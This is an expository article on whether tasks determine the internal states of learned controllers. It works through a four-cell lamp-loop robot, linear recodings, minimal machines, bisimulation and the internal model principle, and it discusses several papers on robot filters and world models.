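# Underdetermination of internal representations in learned control systems

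## Controllers, internal states and the two questions

A control system is a device or organism that acts on its surroundings in response to what its sensors register. A thermostat, for example, measures a room's temperature, compares it with a set point and switches the heating on or off. In a learned control system, the rule that leads from readings to actions is shaped by training or experience instead of being written down by someone. An artificial neural network (many simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength) may learn to steer a robot by trial and error, and a rat may learn a maze. Internal states, such as activity patterns or numbers in a memory, come between the readings and the actions. Engineers and neuroscientists often describe these states as representations of the world, saying for example that one pattern stands for the rat's position and another for the food.

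Descriptions of a controller's internal states raise two questions. The first is whether the task and environment together determine which internal states a system has. They may not, because quite different sets of states might do the same job equally well; this is underdetermination. The second is what the states represent, if anything, which may remain unclear even to someone who knows the states completely. Much of the confusion in this area comes from treating these as one question.

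### The parts of the loop

A controller is the part of a system that turns sensor readings into actions, with or without memory. Everything else, including the robot's own body, is its environment. In *A Mathematical Characterization of Minimally Sufficient Robot Brains*, Sakcak, Timperi and colleagues (2023) model this division as two machines, each of which takes the other's output as input. The external machine (the environment) has states *x*, such as the robot's position, and an action *u* moves it to a new state *x′* = *f*(*x*, *u*). A sensor map *h* gives the reading *y* = *h*(*x*). The internal machine (the controller) has states *ι*, an update rule *ι′* = *φ*(*ι*, *y*), and a policy *π* that picks the next action, *u* = *π*(*ι′*). The machines exchange only *u* and *y*. Since the controller receives *h*(*x*) rather than *x*, the robot can act differently in two places that give the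 same reading only if *ι* differs.

This definition requires less than the one in engineering textbooks. The modern controller that Astrom (2006) describes senses a system, compares its operation with the desired behaviour, and computes corrections from a model of how the system responds. Here a controller may lack such a model, because whether a competent controller needs one is an empirical question. "Internal state" is also defined broadly, as whatever the controller carries from one moment to the next. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists talk about representation, also uses the phrase neutrally, for states that may or may not qualify as representations.

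A road map illustrates the difference between three more terms, reference, content and encoding. A small cross on the map refers to a particular church. Its content is that the church stands at that spot, which is false if someone has pulled the church down. The mapmaker's choice of a cross rather than a dot is a matter of encoding. For controllers, reference is the relation between an internal state and the particular thing or property it is about. The content of a state is what it represents as being the case, which determines what would make it correct or mistaken. The encoding is the way distinctions in the world or the task are arranged across internal states.

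### A robot, four cells and a lamp

A robot moves clockwise around a loop of four cells, numbered 0 to 3, one cell at each time step. Only cell 0 is lit, by a lamp. The robot's only sensor distinguishes lit from dark, so cells 1, 2 and 3 look the same. The robot must beep in cell 2 and stay silent in the others. A controller without memory cannot do this because it would respond the same way in all three dark cells.

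The following three controllers succeed. In each, the action depends on the state the robot carries into a cell and the reading it gets there, and the state then updates. (In the scheme of Sakcak and colleagues, the policy maps the updated state to an action. Controller P would need a third state in that format, but the choice of format doesn't affect anything below.) All three controllers stay silent in a lit cell.

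Controller P stores one bit. A lit reading sets the bit to 0 and a dark reading flips it. P beeps when it is in a dark cell and the bit is 1.

Controller Q has three states. A lit reading puts it into "lamp one step back". The next dark reading moves it to "lamp two steps back", and a second dark reading in a row moves it to "rest", where it stays until the next lit reading. It beeps in "lamp two steps back".

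Controller R stores the number of the cell the robot is about to enter. A lit reading sets the number to 1, and a dark reading adds one, wrapping from 3 back to 0. R beeps when the number is 2.

After the robot first passes the lamp, every lap looks like this. Each state listed is the one the robot is in when it enters that cell.

| Cell | Reading | P's bit | Q's state | R's number | Beep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
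| 1 | dark | 0 | lamp one step back | 1 | no |
| 2 | dark | 1 | lamp two steps back | 2 | yes |
| 3 | dark | 0 | rest | 3 | no |
| 0 | lit | 1 | rest | 0 | no |

No one can tell P, Q and R apart by their beeps alone, but their states differ in what they would let one predict. R's state as the robot enters a cell, before the new reading arrives, shows whether that cell will be lit, because the number is 0 on the way into the lamp cell and at no other time. P's state does not, because its bit is 1 on the way into both cell 0 and cell 2. Q's does not either, because it is "rest" on the way into both cell 3 and cell 0.

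It matters that the test uses only the carried state. Someone who saw both Q at "rest" and a dark reading, and who knew that the loop had four cells, could work out that the robot was in cell 3 and that the lamp came next. But Q doesn't keep this information, because its update rule maps "rest" and a dark reading back to "rest".

P and Q are both simplifications of R. Merging R's numbers 1 and 3 into one state, and 0 and 2 into another, gives P. Merging only 3 and 0 gives Q. Merging any two of Q's states makes it fail, so Q is not just P with a redundant state added. P has two states, the fewest a controller for this task can have. Sakcak and colleagues note that several pairs of internal system and policy may solve one problem, although the minimal system is unique up to relabelling once we specify which histories of readings it must tell apart. The lamp task does not specify which histories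 those are.

Changing the loop reveals differences between the controllers. On a loop of six cells with one lamp, P's bit runs 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 through the dark cells, so P beeps in cells 2 and 4. Q passes through its two lamp states, then rests, and beeps only in cell 2. R also beeps only in cell 2, although it enters cell 4, which is dark, with the number that always preceded the lamp on the old loop. If the loop instead keeps its four cells but the lamp burns out just after the robot passes it, Q beeps once more and then never again, while P beeps in every second cell. R continues to do the task correctly because its count doesn't depend on the lamp after the first lit reading.

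Roboticists have studied larger puzzles of this kind as "combinatorial filters", devices that take in a stream of discrete readings and keep an answer up to date. In *On nondeterminism in combinatorial filters* (2021), two agents move around a circular world that three sensor beams divide into sectors. The filter must use only the beam crossings to track whether both agents are in the same sector, and the aim is to do this with as few states as possible.

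A task does require some internal distinctions, sometimes more than it has possible answers. In one example from Sakcak and colleagues, a robot moves round a ring of regions, each with one red gate and one green gate, and an observer who sees only the colours must report whether the robot has kept going the same way round. The answer is yes or no, but two states are too few. The answer is yes after both red-green and red-green-red, but one more green means that the robot has turned back in the first case and kept going in the second. The smallest filter needs four states: nothing seen yet, last gate red, last gate green, and robot has turned back.

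A task does not fully determine a controller's internal states. *Cover Combinatorial Filters and their Minimization Problem (Extended Version)* (2020) describes a drone that can drive or fly. Its wheels cannot handle grass or the spills in the pantry, but it can use either mode in the living room and the kitchen. If it flies in the living room and drives in the kitchen, a filter with three states is enough, and no other choice allows a smaller one. A choice that the task leaves open can therefore change which internal states the drone needs. The lamp loop leaves a different kind of freedom. Its task sets no requirements for sequences of readings that never occur on four cells, and P, Q and R handle those sequences differently. A filter can be made smaller still if some errors are acceptable. *Improper Filter Reduction* (2017) starts from a filter for an agent in a ring of beam sensors. Some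 of its states can be removed because no sequence of readings reaches them, and others can be merged without changing any output. Any filter smaller than that gives wrong outputs on some sequences. In the ring example, those errors end once the agent crosses a beam that does not border its first region.

### Encoding and content

The two questions are whether the task determines the encoding and whether anything determines the content. In the lamp loop, the task clearly does not determine the encoding. The discussion of the lamp loop has not yet covered the second question, and answering either question leaves the other open.

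The same thing can be represented in different codes. *Towards a Computational Model of Reality* uses the example of numbers, which people can write in Arabic, binary or Roman form. The marks 37, 100101 and XXXVII all stand for thirty-seven, but the code affects which facts about the number are easy to read off. In a passage quoted in *Definition of Representation by Marr*, the vision scientist David Marr defined a representation as a formal system for making certain information explicit, and pointed out that each such system pushes other information into the background. The last digit of 100101 shows that the number is odd, but the binary form hides how many tens it contains, which is easy to see from the three X's in XXXVII. The number is the same in every code, so the discovery that competent controllers use many encodings would not show that their states lack definite content. A simple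 case is a recoding, a reversible relabelling of internal states that leaves behaviour unchanged. If 0 and 1 are swapped everywhere in P, in its rules as well as its memory, it is hard to see how any content the bit had could be lost.

Now hold the code still. The names of Q's states are notes for the reader. The circuit itself has three conditions and some transitions between them, and nothing in it is labelled "lamp two steps back". That label fits the beeping state well enough, but so does "this is cell 2", and so does "beep now". On the four-cell loop the three labels never come apart. Suppose, though, that a wheel slips and the robot spends two moments in cell 1. Q will beep there. If the state meant "this is cell 2", it was mistaken. If it meant "two turns of the wheels since the lamp", it was correct and the wheels were to blame. If it meant "beep now", it was an instruction, and instructions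 are neither true nor false. A complete description of Q's encoding does not choose among these. When the facts that are supposed to fix content leave several contents equally good, the content is indeterminate. (What, if anything, P's bit refers to is a harder case of the same kind.)

Baker and colleagues give two reasons why correlation alone does not determine what a state represents. First, a state can correlate with several things at once. Certain cells in the primary visual cortex respond to a bright patch beside a dark one, and their activity correlates with an edge in the image, with the boundary between two objects, and with an element of some texture. If correlation were enough, the activity would represent all of these. Second, correlation cannot account for misrepresentation. Someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image reaches to the wrong side of an object, and it seems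 natural to say that the visual system has misrepresented where the object is. Yet the person's internal states depend on the scene just as reliably as anyone else's.

For this reason, Baker and colleagues distinguish four things people may mean when they call a state a representation: it carries information; the information is useful for the system's goals; the information is in a format that the rest of the system could use; and the system does use it. Q at "rest" in a dark cell meets the first condition but not the last. An outside observer can infer something about the lamp from that combination, but nothing in Q ever acts on this information.

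The independence also holds in the other direction. If someone proved that every competent controller on the lamp loop must have R's four states, there would be only one encoding, but the question would remain whether R's number 2 means a place or a count of steps. And if we knew from some philosophical theory that Q's beeping state means "this is cell 2", R's number 2 might mean the same, even though it belongs to a different set of states and follows different rules.

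### Levels of difference

P, Q and R count as one solution or three depending on which properties one compares. There are at least five to compare: behaviour on the task, behaviour outside it, dynamics over time, the geometry of activity, and weights or wiring.

The three controllers behave identically on the task. Outside the task, P behaves differently from the other two on the six-cell loop, and all three behave differently from one another when the lamp is dead. Such differences are the easiest evidence of an internal difference to obtain because they do not require access to the controllers' internals, but someone has to think of the right test.

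Dynamics over time means the order in which internal states follow one another. In unbroken darkness P alternates, Q stops, and R cycles through four states, which is why they behave as they do once the lamp is dead. But dynamics can differ even when outputs are always the same. The fable *Two Black Boxes* (Dennett, 1992) describes a program that gives the same output, red or green, every time it receives the same sequence of 10,000 bits, but almost always passes through different intermediate states. The program keeps a copy of every input, so its memory is never quite the same twice.

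When internal states are patterns of activity over many units, each pattern is a point in a space with one axis per unit. Two networks with the same states and transitions can differ in the geometry of these points. The three states of a network that implements Q might lie at the corners of a triangle, or in a row with "lamp two steps back" in the middle. A single downstream unit that takes a weighted sum of its inputs and fires above a threshold can pick out the beeping state from the triangle. It cannot do so from the row, because the beeping state is in the middle and any threshold that includes it also includes one of the ends. Baker and colleagues mean something like this by usable format, and researchers often use decodability by a weighted sum as a stand-in for it.

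The geometry of a network's activity is distinct from the role of each unit. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) points out that rotating the activity space can spread two independent computations over every neuron while keeping each computation in its own subspace, a lower-dimensional slice of the whole space. Single-neuron recordings would change, but the distances and angles between activity patterns would stay the same.

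*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2026) examines how loosely geometry is tied to function in two-layer linear networks, which can be analysed exactly because they only compute weighted sums. Such a network turns an input *x* into *W*₂*W*₁*x*, where *W*₁ and *W*₂ are the connection weights of the two layers and *W*₁*x* is the activity in between. Replacing *W*₁ by *GW*₁ and *W*₂ by *W*₂*G*⁻¹, for any invertible matrix *G*, leaves the output the same for every input but generally changes the activity in between. Braun and colleagues find that networks can compute the same function with dissimilar activity, or different functions with similar activity. They also find that neither low error on new data nor robustness to noise in the inputs ties the activity to the task, whereas robustness to noise in the weights forces the network towards task-specific representations.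 The exact results hold for linear networks, and the results for nonlinear networks come from simulations. Together they suggest that how much a controller's internal activity can vary depends on what is required of it besides doing the task.

The remaining level is the weights, or in a brain the wiring. Renumbering a network's units, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not the behaviour or the distances between activity patterns. Two controllers with identical wiring, starting states and inputs will agree at every other level. Agreement at another level guarantees much less, and even similar activity does not guarantee similar behaviour, because the connections that read out the activity may differ. Degeneracy is the spread of different internal solutions among systems that perform equally well, and a measurement of it means little unless researchers specify the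 level at which they made it.

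## When two controllers are the same up to relabelling

P, Q and R beep in the same places on the four-cell loop but behave differently on other loops. Two controllers might instead give the same actions for every possible sequence of readings, including sequences that their environment never produces. In that case, if neither controller has unnecessary states, the internal states of each are a recoding of the other's. Exact versions of this result exist for controllers that compute with weighted sums and for controllers with finitely many states. A newer version, for robots, compares the internal states with the environment instead of with another controller.

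### A change of basis

A linear controller carries a list of numbers *x*. When a reading *y* arrives it updates the list to *x′* = *Ax* + *By*, and its action is *u* = *Cx*, where *A*, *B* and *C* are fixed matrices. Now choose any invertible matrix *T* and build another controller that carries *z* = *Tx* instead. Substituting *x* = *T*⁻¹*z* gives its rules:

*z′* = *TAT*⁻¹*z* + *TBy*, *u* = *CT*⁻¹*z*.

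Recoding changes the matrices (*A*, *B*, *C*) to (*TAT*⁻¹, *TB*, *CT*⁻¹). If the original and recoded controllers start in corresponding states, they give the same action at every step, because each *T*⁻¹ cancels a *T*.

For example, let *A* = diag(0.5, 0.2), *B* = (1, 1) and *C* = (1, −1). This controller has two memories of its readings, one that keeps half its value at each step and one that keeps a fifth, and its action is the first minus the second. Let *T* = [[1, 1], [0, 1]], written row by row, which replaces the first memory with the sum of both and leaves the second unchanged. The recoded matrices are *A′* = [[0.5, −0.3], [0, 0.2]], *B′* = (2, 1) and *C′* = (1, −2). If both controllers start at zero and receive a single reading of 1 followed by zeros, they run as follows.

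| Steps since the reading | Original state | Recoded state | Action of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 0 |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.2) | (0.7, 0.2) | 0.3 |
| 3 | (0.25, 0.04) | (0.29, 0.04) | 0.21 |
| 4 | (0.125, 0.008) | (0.133, 0.008) | 0.117 |

Someone who recorded these numbers without knowing about *T* would probably describe two different mechanisms. In the original, each number fades on its own. In the recoded version, the second number also pushes the first one down, through the entry −0.3. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles in the original, but their recoded counterparts, (1, 0) and (1, 1), are at 45 degrees. Any *T* preserves the number of dimensions and the eigenvalues of *A*, here 0.5 and 0.2, which set how fast the memories fade. Any quantity that can be computed as a weighted sum of one controller's state can also be computed as a weighted sum of the other's,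 though the weights may differ.

A change of basis always preserves behaviour. Rudolf Kalman proved the converse in the 1960s for minimal linear controllers, whose states use no more numbers than their behaviour needs. If two such controllers have the same input-output behaviour, they have states of the same dimension, and exactly one change-of-basis matrix *T* relates them. A linear controller is minimal exactly when its readings can drive the state from zero to any point in its space (reachability) and any two different states eventually lead to different actions under the same readings (observability).

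The proof gives both controllers the same readings and pairs the states they reach. Every state belongs to a pair because every state is reachable. No state is paired with two others, because those two would produce the same actions for ever, which observability rules out. The pairing preserves sums and multiples, so a matrix can represent it.

Both conditions hold in the example, but they are easy to break. We can give the original controller a third number that follows *x*₃*′* = 0.9*x*₃ + *y*, with weight zero in the action. The behaviour doesn't change, but the controller now keeps a long record of past readings that it never uses. We can give another copy a third number that keeps 0.7 of its value instead of 0.9. The two enlarged controllers have the same size and behaviour, but no *T* connects them because their eigenvalues differ.

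### Histories with the same future

The pairing argument does not really depend on linearity. *G-systems and 4E Cognitive Science* (2025) notes that control theory and reinforcement learning, where agents learn from reward, use the same model up to notation, with internal states, an update rule and a policy. For controllers with finitely many states, the corresponding result is the Myhill–Nerode theorem. It was proved in the late 1950s for machines that read a string of symbols and accept or reject it, but the same construction works for machines that give an output at each step.

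Two histories of readings are equivalent if, whatever readings come next, the machine must respond to them in the same way after either history. A minimal machine has exactly one state for each class of equivalent histories, and any two minimal machines for the same behaviour are identical except for the names of their states.

In unbroken darkness, controller R beeps at the first reading if it starts from number 2, at the second from 1, at the third from 0 and at the fourth from 3. Its four states therefore have different futures, so no smaller machine could match R on every sequence of readings. Q's three states also have different futures in the dark, with a beep at the first reading, a beep at the second, or no beep at all. P's two states differ at the first reading. Each controller is therefore minimal for its own complete behaviour. By the theorem, R is the same up to relabelling as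 any other minimal machine that behaves like R in all circumstances. The theorem does not cover how R relates to P or Q, because they respond differently to long darkness.

Two minimal controllers that are the same up to relabelling can still encode their states in different ways. Sakcak and colleagues, in their work on minimal robot brains, discuss a method of Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire's that describes each state of an environment by the tests that would succeed from it. A test is a series of commands followed by a predicted reading. If every two states differ on at least one test, the lists of successes and failures, updated as the commands arrive, reproduce the environment exactly up to renaming. Four tests are enough for the lamp loop: whether the cell is lit now, after one step, after two steps and after three. Exactly one answer is yes in each cell. A controller could store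 these four yes-or-no predictions in place of R's number. It would still have only four states, but a researcher might well describe the two encodings in quite different terms. The theorem is about the number of states and does not constrain the units or symbols that implement them.

### Building an internal copy of the environment

So far we have compared controllers with each other. *An Internal Model Principle For Robots* (Weinstein, Alshammari and colleagues, 2024) instead asks whether a robot with access only to its own commands and sensor readings can end up with internal states that mirror its surroundings. The paper assumes a world without chance and mostly sets aside the choice of policy, because the robot must be ready for every possible sequence of commands. The argument needs four definitions, all of which the lamp loop can illustrate. In the loop, only the command to move on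 matters, because beeping does not change the robot's position.

A partition sorts states into groups. It is *sufficient* if the current group and the command always determine the next group. If *τ*(*s*, *a*) is the state that follows *s* under command *a*, this means that whenever *s* and *s′* are in the same group, *τ*(*s*, *a*) and *τ*(*s′*, *a*) are also in the same group for every *a*. Sorting the cells of the lamp loop by their readings gives {0} and {1, 2, 3}. This partition is not sufficient, because the same command may take the robot from a dark cell to either a lit or a dark one.

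We can repair the partition by splitting its groups. Cell 3 leads to the lamp and cells 1 and 2 don't, so cell 3 needs its own group. Cell 2 then leads to {3} and cell 1 doesn't, so they must also be separated. The process stops at four groups of one cell each. This is the *minimal sufficient refinement* of the original partition, which has the fewest groups of any sufficient partition that keeps cells with different readings apart.

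Earlier work by the same group showed that such a refinement always exists and is unique. Any two sufficient refinements can be combined by merging every pair of states that either one merges, along with any states linked by a chain of such merges. The result is still sufficient and never mixes readings. Two minimal refinements would therefore combine into one at least as coarse as each, so they must be the same.

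A robot without direct access to the cells can instead sort its own histories of commands. It groups together the histories that end in the same reading, then splits the groups until they are sufficient. Weinstein and colleagues' main theorem is that sorting histories and sorting the environment's states lead to the same structure, provided that commands can take the robot from any state of the environment to any other. On the lamp loop, a history is a number of steps. If the robot starts at the lamp, the refinement sorts these numbers by their remainder after division by four, and the four groups follow one another exactly as the cells and R's states do.

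The third definition concerns prediction. A pairing of a robot with an environment, from given starting states, is *surpriseless* if any two command sequences that bring the robot to the same internal state also bring it to the same reading. Of P, Q and R, only R is surpriseless on the lamp loop, because only its carried state can be used to predict whether the next cell is lit.

The last definition is of a *bisimulation*, a relation between environment states and internal states that meets three conditions. It includes the starting pair. If it includes a pair, it also includes the pair that results from any command. And in every pair, the reading predicted from the internal state matches the actual reading in the environment state. The relation that pairs R's number *n* with cell *n* qualifies. Weinstein and colleagues prove that, in a coupled system where commands can lead from any combined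 state to any other, being surpriseless is equivalent to having a bisimulation of this kind. This is interesting because only the bisimulation is defined in terms of the environment. A robot could in principle check from its own states and readings that nothing surprises it, and the theorem would then guarantee that a bisimulation relates those states to its environment.

A bisimulation is weaker than a copy. Suppose a controller counts steps from 0 to 7 over two laps of the four-cell loop and beeps at 2 and 6. It never receives an unexpected observation, and it has a bisimulation with the loop, but it has two states for every cell. For an isomorphism, a one-to-one match that preserves all the transitions, the internal system must be minimal and the refinement must leave no two environment states merged.

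Weinstein and colleagues show that the condition on the environment holds if commands connect all its states, one state (the marked state) has a reading found nowhere else, and no command takes two different states to a third. The robot can then tell any two states apart by trying the shortest route from one of them to the marked state. If one state is closer, its shortest route reaches the marked state, while the same commands from the other state don't. If both are equally far away, the shortest route from one still can't work from the other, because the two paths would have to merge somewhere. The third requirement allows a merger only if, on one of the paths, the command at that point leaves the robot where it was. Dropping that command would give a shorter route, which is impossible because both paths were already as short as possible.

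The third condition is easy to overlook. For example, a robot might move between a lit hall and two dark closets, one on the left and one on the right, where any command given inside a closet returns it to the hall. The hall's reading is unique, and the robot can reach every place from every other. But the same command leads from both closets to the hall, and nothing the robot does inside a closet reveals which one it is in. The minimal internal system therefore has two states for three places.

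When the conditions hold, very little sensing is enough. In one of the examples that Weinstein and colleagues give, a robot arm has three joints that turn in steps of one degree, with obstacles around it, and its only feedback is a click in one particular position. There could be as many as 46 million positions. An arm that learned to predict the click after every possible series of movements would have to build a copy of the whole space of positions, including the shape the obstacles give it. (The obstacles must not cut off some positions from the rest.)

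### What symmetry leaves undecided

Suppose someone puts a second lamp in cell 2 of the loop. Sorting the cells by readings now gives {0, 2} and {1, 3}. This is already sufficient, because a lit cell always leads to a dark one and a dark cell to a lit one, so the minimal internal system has two states. A robot that starts in cell 0 and one that starts in cell 2 will receive the same readings forever, whatever they do. The readings also don't determine how many cells there are, since a ring of two, four or six cells with alternating lamps would produce the same sequence.

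This is a general result. If an environment has a symmetry, a rearrangement of its states that preserves both readings and transitions, then the minimal refinement merges some of its states. The internal structure matches the environment only after that merging. (The converse fails. The hall with two closets has no such symmetry, because "left" and "right" lead to different closets, but the closets merge anyway.)

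The lamp loop with one lamp has no symmetry of this kind, so the names of R's states are arbitrary but their arrangement is not. There are 24 ways to name its four states 0, 1, 2 and 3, and with the rules rewritten to match, all 24 versions behave identically. No experiment on the robot's behaviour could show that one of them is correct. There are also 24 ways to pair the states one-to-one with the cells, but only four preserve the order in which the states follow one another, and only one of those also pairs the state that precedes a lit reading with the lamp cell. With lamps in cells 0 and 2, two pairings would remain for a four-step counter, and the readings would fit both equally well.

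So the structure determines a best match between the states and the cells, however the states are labelled. This doesn't settle whether the match makes the states *about* the cells, and Weinstein and colleagues hold that any assignment of meanings to internal states is arbitrary.

When outcomes are random, the smallest model is unique only relative to a choice of which kinds of model to allow. *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) studies simulated worlds for testing AI agents, and describes what an agent encounters by the probabilities of outcomes given its actions. Many hidden mechanisms can generate the same probabilities. The models that an agent could compute in real time as it acts all reduce by bisimulation to a canonical one, the ε-transducer. Models can be compressed further if they are allowed to use quasi-probabilities, which behave like probabilities but may be negative,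 but the compressed models are harder to interpret. The paper's theorems also concern models of an environment, which a controller may or may not contain.

The same caution applies to the robot theorems. Weinstein and colleagues call the assumption of sufficiency unrealistic, and the resulting match between internal and external structure too strong for most applications. Their construction runs over an infinite tree of histories, so it shows what would result but gives no practical way to compute it. Its premise also concerns prediction rather than success at a task, and P beeps in the right place even though on every lap it receives an observation that its state did not predict.

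### The least that a policy needs

Sakcak and colleagues start with a policy that succeeds at a task, written as a rule that assigns an action to every complete history of commands and readings. They discard the histories that cannot arise while the robot follows this policy, group the rest by the action the policy assigns, and take a minimal sufficient refinement. The resulting groups are the states of a minimal internal system for that policy. If the robot merged any more histories, it would sometimes choose a different action or lose track of which group it was in.

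The ring of red and green gates shows how this can reduce the number of states. The outside observer needed four internal states, one of them for a robot that has turned back. Sakcak and colleagues also consider a robot that steers itself round the ring. It has one bouncing motion that can pass only green gates and another that can pass only red ones. It uses the first after crossing a red gate and the second after crossing a green one. Three states are enough: nothing crossed yet, last gate red, and last gate green. The robot needs no state for turning back because its policy ensures that it never does.

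Their L-shaped corridor is a similar example. A robot starts at one end of a corridor whose two arms have unknown lengths, and its sensor detects only whether something is blocking its motion. To work out where it is, the robot has to keep track of every combination of position and arm lengths that is consistent with its readings. But to follow the plan of going right until blocked and then up until blocked, it only has to remember which stage it has reached.

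A sensor that reports arrival at a goal gives a sufficient partition by itself, because the next report always determines the next group. But a robot that knows only whether it has arrived usually can't decide where to go.

*Minimally sufficient structures for information-feedback policies*, a later paper by the same group (Sakcak, Weinstein and colleagues, 2025), shows that minimal internal systems for a given policy exist and are unique under mild assumptions. It also argues that a filter which correctly predicts the results of actions may be unnecessary if the robot only needs to choose its next action. In the theorem about surprise, having to predict every reading forces a robot towards the structure of its environment, whereas a robot with a fixed policy is forced only towards the distinctions that the policy uses.

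### From theorems to trained controllers

Trained controllers are seldom minimal, which limits how far these results apply to them. Ordinary training rewards low error but not the removal of spare states or unused dimensions. A network with hundreds of units may use only a few of them, or spread a small computation over all of them, and may keep traces of past readings that never affect an action. Two such networks can then behave identically without any reversible map between their internal states, as with the linear controllers that had a third number.

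Most networks are also nonlinear, which limits the recodings that training could produce. In a typical recurrent network, where activity feeds back at the next time step, the update is *x′* = *g*(*Ax* + *By*), where *g* squashes each unit's value separately. Setting *z* = *Tx* gives *z′* = *Tg*(*AT*⁻¹*z* + *By*). For most choices of *T* this is no longer a network of the same form, although renumbering the units always keeps the form. The recoded system would work just as well as a controller, but a training procedure that adjusts only *A*, *B* and *C* could not produce it with the same units. Linear theory may therefore overstate the differences between trained networks in one respect, but it also leaves out differences that spare units add.

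Some input histories never reach a controller. Sakcak, Weinstein and colleagues call a history attainable if the environment could produce it from some starting state under some commands. Every extension of an unattainable history is also unattainable, so a single impossible reading rules out a whole branch of histories. A task does not constrain behaviour in those branches, but the uniqueness theorems for complete behaviours rely on them. For example, merging R's numbers 3 and 0 to get Q is not sufficient in general, because a dark reading takes 3 to 0 but takes 0 to 1. The merger works on the loop only because a dark reading never arrives when R's number is 0.

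Even controllers with the fewest possible states can differ in this way. Removing P's reset gives a variant whose bit flips at every step, in both lit and dark cells. If the bit is set correctly at the start, the variant also beeps only in cell 2. It has two states, as P does, but swapping 0 and 1 does not turn either controller into the other. They differ only in what happens when the reading is lit and the bit is 0, which never occurs on the four-cell loop. On a five-cell loop it does occur, and P then resets and stays silent in cell 1 of the next lap, while the variant beeps there.

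A task may also permit different actions. A robot that has to reach the opposite side of a ring can go either way round. Controllers that choose different directions will soon receive different readings, so they share no behaviour that a recoding could preserve. P and Q differ less, because once the robot has passed the lamp they differ only on readings that cannot occur in the four-cell loop. Each is the only minimal controller for its own complete behaviour, up to relabelling, and the task accepts both behaviours.

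## Whether a competent controller must model its environment

Controller P beeps in the right cell on every lap, although nobody could predict the lamp from its one bit. Yet many researchers think a controller must contain a model of what it controls to do well, and some believe mathematicians have proved this. Thobani's *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* collects examples of such claims from psychology, neuroscience and robotics. One comes from a paper of advice for new graduate students, which cites two theorems as showing that learning an optimal policy entails learning a model.

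Several such theorems now exist, and they prove different things because each defines "model" differently. Usage of the word also varies elsewhere. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) finds it applied to learned simulators, video generators and even policies, on the view that a policy implicitly contains a model. The theorems below are ordered roughly from the weakest definition to the strongest. The strongest definitions also require a more capable controller, one that can pursue many goals instead of one.

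### Every good regulator

In 1970 the cyberneticians Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". They consider the state *s* of the system, the state *r* of the regulator, and an outcome *z* that depends on both. A good regulator minimizes the entropy of *z*, a measure of how unpredictable the outcome is. Thobani notes that a regulator could do this by holding *z* steady at a bad value, though Conant and Ashby may have thought that holding it steady was the hard part. The regulator counts as a model if *r* is a function of *s*, so that each state of the system always comes with the same state of the regulator.

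Suppose, for example, that *s* is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and that the regulator can choose *a*, *b* or *c*. In state 1, *a* and *b* give outcome 0, while *c* gives 1. In state 2, only *c* gives 0. A regulator that picks *a* or *b* at random in state 1 and always picks *c* in state 2 gets outcome 0 every time, so no regulator could do better, but its choice is not a function of *s*. If it always picks *a* in state 1 instead, it does equally well and becomes a model.

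The general proof works in the same way. A regulator that minimizes the entropy of the outcome must produce a single outcome for each state of the system. If it produced two, it could lower the entropy by always producing the one that is more common overall. Any moves it mixes in a given state must therefore have the same effect, and it can drop all but one. So if a good regulator exists, there is one whose state is a function of the system's state. Conant and Ashby set the others aside as unnecessarily complex. But the regulator with the coin is still a good regulator, and Thobani adds that a device without randomness may be harder to build than one with some.

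The definition of a model is also very weak, because it allows constant functions. Thobani imagines a golf green that slopes so that every putt drops into the hole. A putter fixed at 63 degrees is then a perfect regulator. Its angle is a function of the hole's position, but only because the angle never changes. On the lamp loop, P, Q and R all count as models in this sense, because during normal running the cell the robot enters determines the state it carries there. A controller that has only one state and never beeps would also count, although it fails at the task.

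### The internal model principle

In 1976 Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved a more demanding result for linear controllers, the internal model principle, which Wonham later stated for systems in general. For example, a constant disturbance *d* pushes on a quantity that should stay at zero, and the controller adds a correction *c*, so the error is *d* + *c*. The controller sees only the error and updates *c* to *c* − 0.5(*d* + *c*). If *d* = 4 and *c* starts at 0, the error shrinks towards zero as 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and so on, while *c* approaches −4. Once the error has gone, the controller gets no more information about the disturbance but must keep pushing against it. It can do so because *c* stays constant when the error is zero, as the disturbance does. To cancel a steadily oscillating disturbance, a linear controller would need a part that oscillates at the same frequency by itself.

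The general version has three components: an environment that produces disturbances, a plant (the thing being controlled) and a controller. According to Thobani, it relies on four assumptions.

- Internal stability: the environment's state determines the states of the plant and the controller. In the example, *c* settles at −*d*.
- Detectability: while regulation is perfect, the full sequence of controller states reveals which state the environment started in.
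- Perfect regulation: the whole system stays within a set of good states, or at least ends up there.
- Error feedback: while the system is in a good state, the controller's present state alone determines its next one.

The conclusion is that the controller has an internal model, which here means that it runs autonomously and that the function from environment states to controller states is one-to-one. Autonomy follows directly from the assumptions of error feedback and perfect regulation, so only the one-to-one property needs proof. Suppose two environment states corresponded to the same controller state. The controller would then go through the same sequence of states in both cases, because its present state determines all later ones. The environment's starting state could not be inferred from that sequence, which contradicts detectability.

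In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) restate the principle and argue that some of its assumptions are very strong. One assumption, error feedback, rules out any controller that works despite noise and must keep the plant within a margin around a target, because such a controller must keep reacting even when nothing is wrong. They also find it hard to motivate the assumption that each state of the environment occurs with exactly one state of the whole system, which amounts to internal stability. Without this assumption, they can prove only that the controller models the whole system, including itself. Their definition of a model is also looser, because it allows a model to merge states of the modelled system as long as the resulting partition is sufficient.

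The lamp loop shows how these definitions differ. R's numbers match the cells one-to-one, and during normal running each number determines the next, so R has a model by either definition. P's bit alternates between 0 and 1 during normal running, so it is autonomous, but its sequence is the same whether the robot starts in cell 1 or cell 3. P therefore has a model only by the looser definition of Baltieri and colleagues. Q has no model by either definition, because "rest" sometimes leads to "rest" and sometimes to "lamp one step back", depending on the reading. Q does the task as well as R, but it violates error feedback, so the principle doesn't apply to it.

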